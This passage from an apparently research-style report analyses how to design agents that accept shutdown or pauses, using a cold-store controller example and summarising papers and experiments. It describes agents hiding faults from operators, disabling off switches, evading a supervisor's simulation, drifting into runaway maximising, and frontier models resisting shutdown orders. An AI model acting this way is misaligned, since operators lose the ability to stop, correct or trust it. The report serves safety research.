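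He proves that in a single round, the best policy for such an agent is to wait for approval, preserve the switch, tell the truth and limit its side effects, and then to do the task as well as it can. If the agent has learned its objectives slightly wrongly or plans imperfectly, the upper bound on its chance of breaking a rule grows in proportion to the error. Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that build helpers, if the helpers inherit the same objectives.

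The many-round theorem is of limited use for upkeep. Its conditions on the weights can all hold only if each round counts less than a tenth as much as the one before. The paper doesn't state this, but it follows from the conditions. With hourly rounds, a penalty two hours away would count less than 1% as much as an immediate one, so the agent could hardly prepare for a hot afternoon. An agent that looked further ahead might still behave well, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. The agent also has to seek approval for every action, so a controller that adjusted its pump once a minute would have to ask 1,440 times a day.

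Nayebi also proves that the agent leaves people no worse off on average, but only under versions of Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions. An unattended store does not meet the caution condition.

### What priority leaves open

Strict priority determines how the agent responds to an order, but not whether it prefers to receive one. Benavoli and colleagues treat the person's request as given, but in the cold store, the agent may be able to influence it.

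Suppose again that there is a 50% chance of a shutdown order, which the agent could lower to 10% by hiding a fault. It will obey whatever order comes, so both options score the same on obedience. The choice then depends on the temperature score, which is about 950 points better if the agent hides the fault. The agent wouldn't cut the wire to the off switch, because it might then be unable to obey a later order. But it would hide the fault to make the operators less likely to want a shutdown, so it fails test 2.

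Scoring the hours after an order as zero would make the agent provoke an order instead, as active-time scoring does. The second layer therefore needs something like compensation or neutrality, so that the agent scores no better or worse if the order comes.

Nayebi's truthfulness rule closes part of this gap, because it forbids the agent to tell the operators that a faulty thermometer is working. But an agent that says nothing makes no false statement, and has no more side effects than one that does nothing. None of the four higher objectives seems to require the agent to report the fault.

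Strict priority also works badly with small probabilities. Suppose the agent could make the off switch more reliable, raising its chance of obeying a future order from 99.98% to 99.99%, by neglecting the store for a day. Under strict priority, it would let the food spoil. An agent with a 10,000-point penalty for disobedience would value the same improvement at only 1 point, which makes the finite penalty the better design for this purpose.

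Benavoli and colleagues recognise the general problem. A robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, because driving always carries some risk of killing somebody. They think stop orders are easier to handle because the instruction is clear and its consequences are easier to model. That is a good reply once somebody has given the order, since the agent can just stop, but it is weaker when the agent is still deciding how carefully to guard its off switch. The designer could limit the priority to orders already given, but the agent would then have no special reason to keep the switch working before an order comes.

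One clear advantage of priority over utility indifference is that the agent's objective still counts the temperature after shutdown. If the agent expects a 50% chance of shutdown, it will therefore give up 5 points to install the back-up cooler.

Designers would probably have to build in the ordering. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if the training examples don't record whether a person had asked the agent to stop, it learns a single preference for being on or off, depending on which was more common. They suggest fixing the obedience layer in advance and learning only the task from examples, but leave how to implement this to future work.

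### Letting the order change the agent's estimate

A fixed penalty and a priority rule set in advance how the agent ranks being off. In the off-switch game, the agent learns the ranking from the person's decision. Thorstad used the same idea to argue that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever its user wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the user either allows the action or switches the robot off. Being off is worth 0, and the action is worth U, which only the user knows.

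A perfectly rational user allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore gets the robot the better of U and 0 in every case:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can expect if it decides alone. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because it learns from a press that the action would have been a mistake.

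To use this in the cold store, the designer has to replace the temperature objective with the aim of giving the operators what they want, which includes cold food. Suppose refrigerant may be leaking into the neighbour's flat. The operators know whether it is, but the agent doesn't. Running for the day is worth 2,376 points more than leaving the store unattended, but if there is a leak, running also does 10,000 points of harm.

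| Chance of a leak | Value of carrying on regardless | Value of letting the operators decide | Error rate at which the agent stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,376 | 2,138 | 26% |
| 1% | 2,276 | 2,352 | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 2,366 | 2,374 | 0.3% |

The second and third columns give values relative to being off. The third assumes the operators never make a mistake, and the last assumes they choose wrongly equally often whether or not there is a leak.

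With a 10% chance of a leak, the operators' judgement is worth 762 points to the agent, so it would repair a broken off switch and report a fault that might affect their decision. The agent with compensation had no reason to do either. This agent also doesn't seek shutdown for its own sake, so it passes tests 2, 3 and 4 as long as it remains unsure and trusts the operators.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out when a robot should defer to a user who makes mistakes. They assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot defers if

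σ² × S > |μ| × C

C is the probability that the user overrules the robot's best guess. S measures how much more likely the user is to allow an action as it gets better. The left side is large when the robot is unsure and the user has good judgement. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if the user overruled it at random. A robot that is certain of U has zero variance, so it defers only to a user who never makes a mistake. The paper's example of a user whom the robot should not obey is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

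*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that the paper unrealistically models an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option.

### Where deference runs out

An agent has less reason to defer to its operators as it learns more. As the chance of a leak falls from 10% to 0.1%, the value of the operators' judgement falls from 762 points to less than 8. The agent will then ignore operators who are wrong even 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against keeping a robot artificially unsure, because it would then be bad at its job. They also note that in their game the user's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had another source, such as a leak detector in a cold store,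 it might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide whether to stop.

Operators' mistakes matter more in upkeep because a needless shutdown leaves the store warm. With a separate back-up cooler installed, a needless shutdown loses 72 points over the day instead of 2,376. If the chance of a leak is 0.1%, the agent would tolerate an operator error rate of 12% with the back-up cooler, compared with 0.3% without it.

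Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The first reason undermines the game's central argument, which relies on the user's decision being useful information. The second is harder to dismiss in practice, since operators may press a switch by mistake or because of a false alarm.

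Even sensible operators can look unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues consider people who have to choose between options they cannot compare, such as slightly fresher food and a lower electricity bill. They may choose one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that doesn't model its own uncertainty would treat this inconsistency as error and stop deferring to them. The paper recommends letting people say that they cannot compare the options.

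The game also assumes that the user knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

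| Operating system | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user can't tell whether it has old or new code. The user's best policy is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the user's policy stays the same but the average payoff rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

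In this example, the user benefits from being bypassed. But operators who saw a controller ignore its off switch would have trouble telling whether doing so was justified.

Garber and colleagues prove that no policy does better than always deferring if the user knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. A cold-store agent should therefore give the operators its full temperature log. But giving the user only some of the missing information, or adding a limited channel for messages, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less. These results assume a single decision, a rational user and feedback that takes no time or effort.

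Nayebi's agent avoids this problem because its top objective is to wait, regardless of what anyone knows. In the file example it would earn 1 instead of 1.75. That loss seems reasonable when a wrong decision could be serious, but too large for routine adjustments to a pump.

### When off is the best state of all

If "off" is too attractive, the agent will work only until it can stop. Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown an AI's only final goal and offering it access to the off switch in exchange for work. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making shutdown the primary goal and useful work the second-best option. Like the tripwire that Martin and colleagues suggested, both proposals are meant as safeguards against dangerously capable AI.

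Conitzer lists several ways this could go wrong. The AI might shut itself down destructively, spend time arranging the world to make sure its plan worked, or first create other AI systems to check it had succeeded. People might also come to depend on the AI for years before it found a way to stop.

### An agent that is off and a plant that is safe

None of these methods keeps the food cold once the agent has stopped. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which equipment presents no unreasonable risk, which may not be the same as having the power off. A lift's brakes clamp when the power fails, so a lift without power is fairly safe. An aircraft whose autopilot has switched off is safe only if somebody is flying it. Benavoli and colleagues use the autopilot example to argue that the surroundings have to make shutdown safe, through a qualified pilot or, if there is none, a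 fail-safe state.

Automated driving has a similar idea called the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not finish its trip. Switching off the driving computer on a motorway leaves the car moving. Stopping in the fast lane is better, and stopping on the hard shoulder is usually better still. Some systems rely on a person to take over, while more automated ones have to stop the vehicle themselves.

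The right safe state for the cold store depends on why the operators want to stop the agent. If the agent's thermometer is faulty, the cooling should continue under a simple thermostat. If refrigerant is leaking, the cooling should stop too, and somebody should move the food. The operators therefore need separate commands for the agent and the cooling.

The law gives little guidance on stopping AI agents. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or what the stop must preserve.

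Reaching a safe state can take time, which gives the agent an excuse to keep running. A designer can avoid this by taking the decision about when to shut down away from the agent. For example, a stop order could start a five-minute timer in separate hardware. The agent would use that time to close valves and save its records. The hardware would then cut the agent's power and connect the thermostat, whether or not the agent judged the store ready.

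A thermostat that held the store at 6 °C would also reduce what the agent has at stake. In a design that gives stop orders strict priority, the thermostat would cut the agent's incentive to hide a fault from about 950 points to about 29. The agent's objective would still count the temperature after the agent stopped, so the operators should keep the thermostat's off switch out of the agent's reach.

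## What happens when the agent is paused and then resumes?

Operators will often want to pause a controller, perhaps to clean the coils or install an update. An agent that expects to resume has less to lose than one that expects to be shut down, but the store will have warmed up by the time it resumes.

Suppose the operators order a two-hour pause and nobody runs the pump. If the objective counts those hours, they add 200 points to the penalty, compared with 2 if the agent keeps running. Disabling the switch adds only 20, so the agent resists. But the pause adds 198 more points than running whether the mandate has a day left or a year, so a one-off penalty of just over 178 for disobedience would be enough to make the agent comply. A shutdown at the start of a year-long mandate would need a penalty of more than 867,000.

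These figures assume that the store warms and cools at once. In a slower store, the agent can have more reason to resist a pause than a shutdown. Suppose the store warms by 1 °C an hour with the pump off and cools equally fast with it on:

- Shutdown with three hours left: the deviation grows from 1 °C to 4 °C, for a penalty of 21. Resisting scores −23, so the agent complies.
- Three-hour pause in the middle of the mandate: the agent then needs another three hours to cool the store, which adds another 21. Complying scores −42 and resisting −26, so the agent resists.

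### Averaging over the long run

A designer could score the agent by its long-run average penalty, which is the total after T hours divided by T, as T grows without limit. A two-hour pause adds 198 points to the total, so it raises the average by 198/T. That is 1.18 points an hour after a week and 0.02 after a year. Because the increase shrinks to zero as T grows, neither this pause nor a month-long one changes the agent's score.

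The 20 points for disabling the switch disappear in the same way, so the agent has no reason to comply either. With a single pause, complying and disabling the switch score the same.

Regular pauses still affect the average because their total loss keeps growing. With a two-hour pause every week, the average settles at 2.18 instead of 1. Disabling the switch for good would bring it back to 1, since the one-off loss from doing so would disappear from the average. The agent would therefore accept any finite loss to escape regular maintenance, even if it took only five minutes a year. Pauses drop out of the average only if they keep getting rarer, for example if each gap is twice as long as the last.

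The criterion doesn't help with shutdown, because a permanently unattended store averages 100. It also works only if the mandate has no end, because over a fixed period, dividing every total by the same number of hours doesn't change which option is best.

### A controller that over-corrects

An agent that accepts a pause may still behave badly after it. Control engineers know one version of this problem as integrator windup. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in the refining, chemical and paper industries, which found that 97% of regulatory controllers used a method called PID control. Its two most common terms are:

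u(t) = kₚe(t) + kᵢ ∫ e(τ) dτ

In the cold store, u is the power the controller commands from the pump, e is the number of degrees the store is above the set point, and kₚ and kᵢ are constants. The integral adds up past errors and keeps changing the command until the error is zero, so the store doesn't settle slightly too warm.

The integral can cause overshoot when the command has no effect. Åström and Murray describe a car on cruise control that meets a hill too steep for its engine. The throttle reaches its limit, the car slows, and the integral keeps growing until the car regains its set speed 20 seconds later. By then the command is so far above the limit that the throttle stays fully open, and the car overshoots for about another 15 seconds.

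A pause can do the same if the controller keeps calculating while disconnected from the pump. Suppose half power holds the store at 4 °C and full power would cool it to −6 °C. For simplicity, the controller uses only the integral term, with kᵢ at 5 percentage points of power per degree per hour, and the temperature responds at once.

1. Before the pause, the integral stands at 50%.
2. During the two-hour pause, the store is 10 degrees too warm, so the integral rises by 50 points an hour and reaches 150%.
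3. When the controller resumes, the pump runs at full power. The store drops to −6 °C and stays there for an hour, until the integral has fallen to 100%.
4. The pump then gradually returns to half power.

The over-correction adds 150 points to the penalty. An agent that foresaw this would count the pause as a penalty of 350 points instead of 200, and so would have more reason to resist the pause.

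The simplest remedy is to freeze the integral during the pause. It stays at 50%, and the store goes straight back to 4 °C. Another remedy, back-calculation, corrects the integral using the gap between the pump's actual power and the command:

rate of change = kᵢe + k × (actual power − commanded power)

With k at 10 per hour, the command settles at 5% during the pause instead of rising to 150%. Åström and Murray suggest making k a multiple of kᵢ, but not so large that measurement noise resets the integral.

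Freezing works better when the pump has been off, because the controller restarts at the power that held 4 °C before. If someone else has been running the pump, back-calculation is the better choice. For example, if a technician has held the store at 4 °C by hand with the pump at 60%, the controller's command follows the pump to about 60%, so the power doesn't jump when automatic control resumes.

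Engineers call such a smooth switch bumpless transfer. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a procedure for moving from manual to automatic control. The controller takes the current reading as its target and stores the manual command in its memory. It repeats both steps until the memory is full, then takes over. If the reading has been steady and the controller has an integral term, its first command equals the last manual one.

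The same idea works for switching between two automatic controllers, so it is useful for handover to a successor. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) gives the incoming controller the internal state whose implied history best matches the actual commands and readings. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) reports smooth switches between two control methods even while the system was still settling. Bumpless transfer protects only the first moments after a switch, so a successor that takes over smoothly may still perform badly later.

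### Rewards for cooling the store again

An agent can also gain from a pause if its reward is the fall in its drive, as in the work of Yoshida and colleagues. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines the same reward for animals, with a matching punishment when the drive rises.

Keramati and Gutkin do not discuss switching agents off, so the application to pauses is this report's own. With the squared deviation as the drive, the agent earns 99 points for cooling the store from 14 °C to 5 °C after it resumes. If it also lost 99 points as the store warmed during the pause, the gain and loss cancel. But if the software stops recording during the pause and treats the warm store as a fresh start, the agent keeps the 99 points without losing any for the warming.

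It would then accept a loss of up to 99 points to be paused, and would seek another pause as soon as it had cooled the store. A two-hour pause every day would earn it 693 points a week while adding 1,386 to the true penalty.

Penalizing the drift removes this motive. With a discount of 1% an hour, the agent loses 99 points at the start of the pause and earns back the equivalent of 97 two hours later. The net loss of 2 points is too small to justify disabling the switch. But in a shutdown the agent loses 99 points and can't earn them back, so it would give up 20 points to prevent one.

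### Interruptions during learning

Pauses can also distort what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. The designers want it to carry boxes, but it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot earns nothing when this happens, so it learns that carrying is worth about 0.5 and stays indoors to sort.

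Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's actions rather than an event in its environment. While interrupted, the agent follows a policy its designers chose, such as stopping all movement. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still passes Armstrong's test, which requires it to learn as if there will be no more interruptions.

Whether a learning algorithm has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both learn a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step, they move that value towards a target:

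- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any next action
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the next action actually taken

Suppose that when a certain fault occurs, the operators force the pump off for an hour half the time. That hour scores −1 with the pump on and −100 with it off. Ignoring discounting and everything after that hour, Q-learning values this state at −1, because the best action is to run the pump. Sarsa values it at −50.5, the average of the two outcomes. A Sarsa agent would therefore accept up to 49.5 points of extra penalty to avoid states in which the operators tend to step in.

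The Q-learning agent has no such incentive. It still learns that a store warms up when the pump is off, but it attributes this to the action "pump off", which it wouldn't have chosen. Sarsa needs a small change to behave the same way. During an interruption, its target should use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operators forced.

The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the button cannot always work at first. On one schedule, a press takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the current state. This probability is 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the method blocks the unwanted learning only if this kind of change is slow enough. It adds that switching off learning during a stop may not help, because ending a trial early still limits the agent's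 total reward.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption fails for a cold store once the food has spoiled, because cooling can't make the food fresh again.

Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic, computable environment. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being stopped. The guarantee is weaker here, because only the agent's average shortfall has to shrink to zero in the long run. On the schedule in their proof, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps.

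### Agents that plan around pauses

Safe interruptibility doesn't cover an agent that knows pauses are coming and plans around them. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a small example. An agent can earn a reward of 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or move to one where it earns 1 per step but people may force it to take an action worth nothing. If each step counts half as much as the one before, staying is worth 1.8. Moving would be worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time, so an agent that takes them into account stays. The cold-store agent that disables its switch before a pause plans the same way.

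Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Q-learning result to any rule that changes an agent's actions. They show that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether its objective takes the changed actions into account. Earlier work, including *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), had instead distinguished off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, from on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, but an on-policy version of Sarsa can ignore interruptions too.

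They tested four algorithms in two simulated mazes. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action actually taken | Yes | No |
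| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

An agent that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to itself, which is a serious drawback. A cold-store controller like this might overload its pump until the pump often failed to respond. Langlois and Everitt suggest treating damage as a change in the agent's surroundings. In the cold store, the software would record what the pump did during a forced pause, but during a fault it would record what the agent commanded.

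In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour before letting it act, and stopped it if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in its reward. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning produced an agent that exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Langlois and Everitt argue that the second result is better because it exposes the flaw, even though that agent received less reward.

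Evolution strategies select policies only by total reward, so they favour any policy that evades the supervisor. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also lists policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and A2C, as not safely interruptible. The reassuring result for Q-learning is therefore hard to apply to many modern systems. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning together, where interruptions can change the joint policy they learn.

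Orseau and Armstrong leave the problem of scheduled interruptions unsolved, such as an hour's stop at 2 a.m. every night. They want the agent to prepare for the stop without resisting it, and think this may need a completely different solution. Scheduled interruptions are probably the most common kind for agents that do upkeep. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare by cooling the store a little extra at 1 a.m.

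### How to score a pause

The scoring rules considered so far treat the same two-hour pause very differently. The table again assumes that the store warms and cools instantly, and it leaves out discounting.

| Scoring rule | Effect of the pause on the score | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Count every paused hour | −198 | Disables the switch |
| Skip paused hours, as in active-time scoring | +2 | Seeks pauses |
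| Reward improvement, with no charge for drift | +99 | Seeks pauses |
| Reward improvement and charge for drift | 0 | Has no preference |
| Charge paused hours at the agent's normal rate | 0 | Has no preference |

In the slower store, even the last rule gives the agent a reason to avoid a pause. The rule looks best because it keeps the ordinary penalty for the hours when the agent is running, but those hours include the recovery. After a three-hour pause, cooling the store again adds 21 points, 18 more than three normal hours, so the agent would accept a penalty of up to 18 points to avoid the pause.

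A sound rule should cover the recovery too, by crediting the agent with those 18 points when it resumes. The designer has to fix the amount at that moment, because a credit that grew with the time taken would reward delay. If the agent then cools the store slowly, it incurs the extra penalty itself, so it still has a reason to hurry.

Full credit gives the agent no reason to prepare for a pause, which is a known weakness of utility indifference. A designer can do better when pauses are announced. Suppose the agent normally holds the slower store at exactly 4 °C, and the operators announce a two-hour pause. Without preparation, the store warms to 6 °C and takes two hours to recover, for a total penalty of about 5.3. If the agent first cools the store to 3 °C, it warms only to 5 °C, and the total penalty is about 1.3, including what accrues during preparation and recovery.

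The designer could score the agent on the actual temperatures and give it a fixed allowance of 1.3 points for the pause. An agent that prepares well then loses nothing, while one that does nothing loses 4 points. An allowance of 5.3 would be too generous, because a well-prepared agent would gain 4 points from every pause and start to seek more pauses. The right allowance depends on how fast the store warms, so the designer has to measure that first. An unannounced pause still needs full credit, because the agent had no chance to prepare.

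Preparing for a pause is also risky, because the pause may not happen. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats received a warning signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the injection, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A cold-store agent that prepares for a pause could likewise leave the store too cold if the operators cancel the pause at the last minute.

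### Turning the agent down instead of off

For upkeep, reducing the agent's activity in steps often makes more sense than stopping it at once. Pihlakas suggests this throttling for systems that have become too important to switch off. A squared penalty also favors throttling, because small deviations add very little to the total. In the next table, the operators limit the pump to a share of its normal cooling, and the last column shows how long the limit can last before disabling the switch becomes worthwhile for the agent.

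| Cooling allowed | Store temperature | Penalty per hour | Longest limit accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 °C | 4 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 50% | 9 °C | 25 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 12 °C | 64 | 19 minutes |
| None | 14 °C | 100 | 12 minutes |

Four hours at half cooling adds 100 points, while two hours with no cooling adds 200, although both cut the pump's work by the same amount.

Throttling an agent in small steps doesn't help if the agent expects to be stopped completely at the end. It would then add up the losses from the whole sequence and might resist the first step. Throttling works best when the operators can hold at each step and then either throttle the agent further or ease off.

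The operators can often limit the agent without limiting the cooling. They might let it adjust the pump once an hour instead of once a minute, or let it only suggest settings while a thermostat runs the pump. Orseau and Armstrong's framework allows this because the designers can choose any policy to take over during an interruption. If the operators do limit the pump itself, the controller needs protection against windup, because the pump can then hit its limit as the car's throttle did on the hill.

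Restarting can happen in steps too. Perez notes that the binding rules on stopping AI systems also don't fully specify when a system may resume. His example is two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 after a US government order. A method of bypassing the models' safeguards had prompted the order, and access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block that method. In the cold store, the operators could first let a repaired agent suggest pump settings, compare these with the thermostat's for a day, and then give the agent control of the pump again.

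Throttling is the wrong response when continuing at all is dangerous. For example, running the pump at half power would keep a refrigerant leak going.

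## Do trained AI systems hold to the objective they are given and stop when told?

Every design so far assumes the agent has the objective its designers wrote. But designers can't install an objective directly in most modern AI systems. They reward behaviour during training, or describe the task in a prompt, and hope the system pursues what they meant. If the agent learns a different goal, even the right penalties and compensation may have no effect on it.

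### Goals that fit the training equally well

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) illustrates the problem with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to reach a coin at the end of each level. If somebody then moves the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the training favoured reaching the coin.

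They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals that fit an agent's training in this way, and ask how many of these goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Suppose the agent can shut down or move to any of three running states, where it can stay indefinitely, and training covered none of these four outcomes. Four possible goals each give 1 point for a different outcome and nothing for the rest. All four goals fit the training equally well, but the agent shuts down under only one of them.

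The proof generalises this example:

1. Take any training-compatible goal under which the agent shuts down.
2. Swap the reward for being off with the reward for a running state that the agent can keep returning to. Training covered neither state, so the new goal fits it just as well.
3. The agent now avoids shutdown. It collects the reward for being off only once, but it can collect the reward for the running state again and again.

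If there are n such running states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown. This minimum is 75% with three running states and 99% with 99.

The result assumes that rewards are never negative, but a deviation penalty is never positive. If we subtract 2 from every reward in the example, being off loses the agent 1 or 2 points once. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a running state loses it a discounted total of 10 or 20. The agent then shuts down under all four goals, for the same reason that active-time scoring makes the cold-store agent seek shutdown. But if it keeps losing points after it stops, as in the base case, three of the four goals again favour staying on.

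The proof also requires that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state that training covered. This fits the cold store poorly, because an agent that resists shutdown goes back to running a pump at about 5 °C, as it did throughout training. The proof would apply only if the disabled switch made every later state count as new.

### Are all those goals equally likely?

Krakovna and Kramar turn a count of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. They present this as a simplification and want future work to examine how likely it is to hold.

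Thorstad finds Krakovna and Kramar's assumption implausible. He imagines somebody who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time and could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. A decent person walks away, and adding more bad options hardly changes the chance of that. Under the assumption, an artificial agent would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, and each added option would make walking away less likely.

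Thorstad thinks this assumes that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met. Current systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour some shutdown requests may honour new ones.

This is a strong objection to the probability, but it doesn't resolve the underlying problem. If a controller has never received a stop order in training, its rewards don't distinguish "keep the store cold" from "keep the store cold unless told to stop". Thorstad accepts that there may be a case for giving agents more experience of shutdown requests during training. Experiments are then needed to find out which goal an agent learns.

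### Language models on homeostatic tasks

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep a quantity at its target. Each task was run 10 times on each of two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 steps per run.

In the simplest task, each of the two models managed a single level inside a simulated body. At each step, the model was given the current level and chose how much food to eat, and then a random change raised or lowered the level. The model was also given its reward, which fell when the level was too high or too low. When the level was too high, the right response was to eat nothing and wait. Both models largely succeeded at the task.

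Both models often failed at a second task, which had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then began to consume too much of the second resource, and that level finished 227 above its target. In another run, it raised its consumption of the second resource by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a single step. That level finished 10,978 above its target, while the first stayed close to 100.

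The models had everything they needed at each step. A rule a few lines long, to eat when a level was low and wait when it was high, would have done better than they did.

Two further tasks were not homeostatic:

- Sustainable harvesting: the model harvested a crop that grew back more slowly when less of it was left. GPT-4o mini tended to harvest too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much, though neither destroyed the crop.
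- Balancing two harvests: each extra unit of a resource earned less than the one before, so the model did best by dividing its 10 units a step between two resources. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 into the first resource from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models to balance the two helped, but some runs still failed.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta give no overall failure rates in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*. They explain that averages would hide the pattern, because runs fail at different steps and a run that favours one objective can cancel out a run that favours the other. That is a good reason to show individual runs, but a count of failed runs would also have been useful. Without one, the experiment shows that this kind of drift happens but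 doesn't show how common it is.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations but don't claim to have established any. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, even after the situation has changed. They may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. Or their training may have added up different rewards so that a surplus of one could make up for a shortage of another, which a homeostatic objective is meant to rule out.

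The results are fairly encouraging for a controller that manages only a temperature, but less so for the repairs that add variables, such as a readiness penalty for the back-up cooler, the temperature log or the handover notes. A model that drifted into maximising one of these might neglect the store. It might also lose much more by stopping, since the cold-store arithmetic relies on an hourly penalty that can't exceed 100. Newer models may well do better, but some runs succeeded for a long time before failing, so a short test wouldn't show an improvement.

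### Stopping before the work is finished

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, that tested whether thirteen models would stop when told. The models worked through a list of maths problems, and partway through, each learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

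OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to do a task without telling them that stopping mattered more.

Explicit instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with it | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
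| Put it above every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

(Thorstad gives only Grok 4's figures for the two stronger instructions.)

The last instruction puts into words the strict priority that Benavoli and colleagues recommend. A model that fully adopted this priority would never resist, but Grok 4 still did about 1 time in 50, which suggests that stating a priority in a prompt does not always make a model fully adopt it.

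Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined the same behaviour in 2025, before the journal version of the paper appeared. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers added an explanation of how to comply to the stronger instructions. The models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

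We would expect the second result from an agent that cares about the outcome and trusts its successor. But the explanation may simply have made the request clearer, and in the replacement experiments, many models argued against a better successor when given the role of the system it would replace.

Thorstad concludes that the experiment gives little reason to expect widespread resistance, because it used one task in which continuing did no serious harm, and the problem lay largely with one model. The last point is fair for the runs with explicit instructions, but without those instructions three models resisted nearly every time. Operators can't count on foreseeing every instruction they will need.

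### Stop requests in the middle of real work

Biyani and colleagues tested shutdown across many more tasks. They take a recording of an AI agent at work, cut it off at some point and add a request to stop. The model under test receives the shortened recording as its own history, followed by the request. It can then stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the trusted operator.

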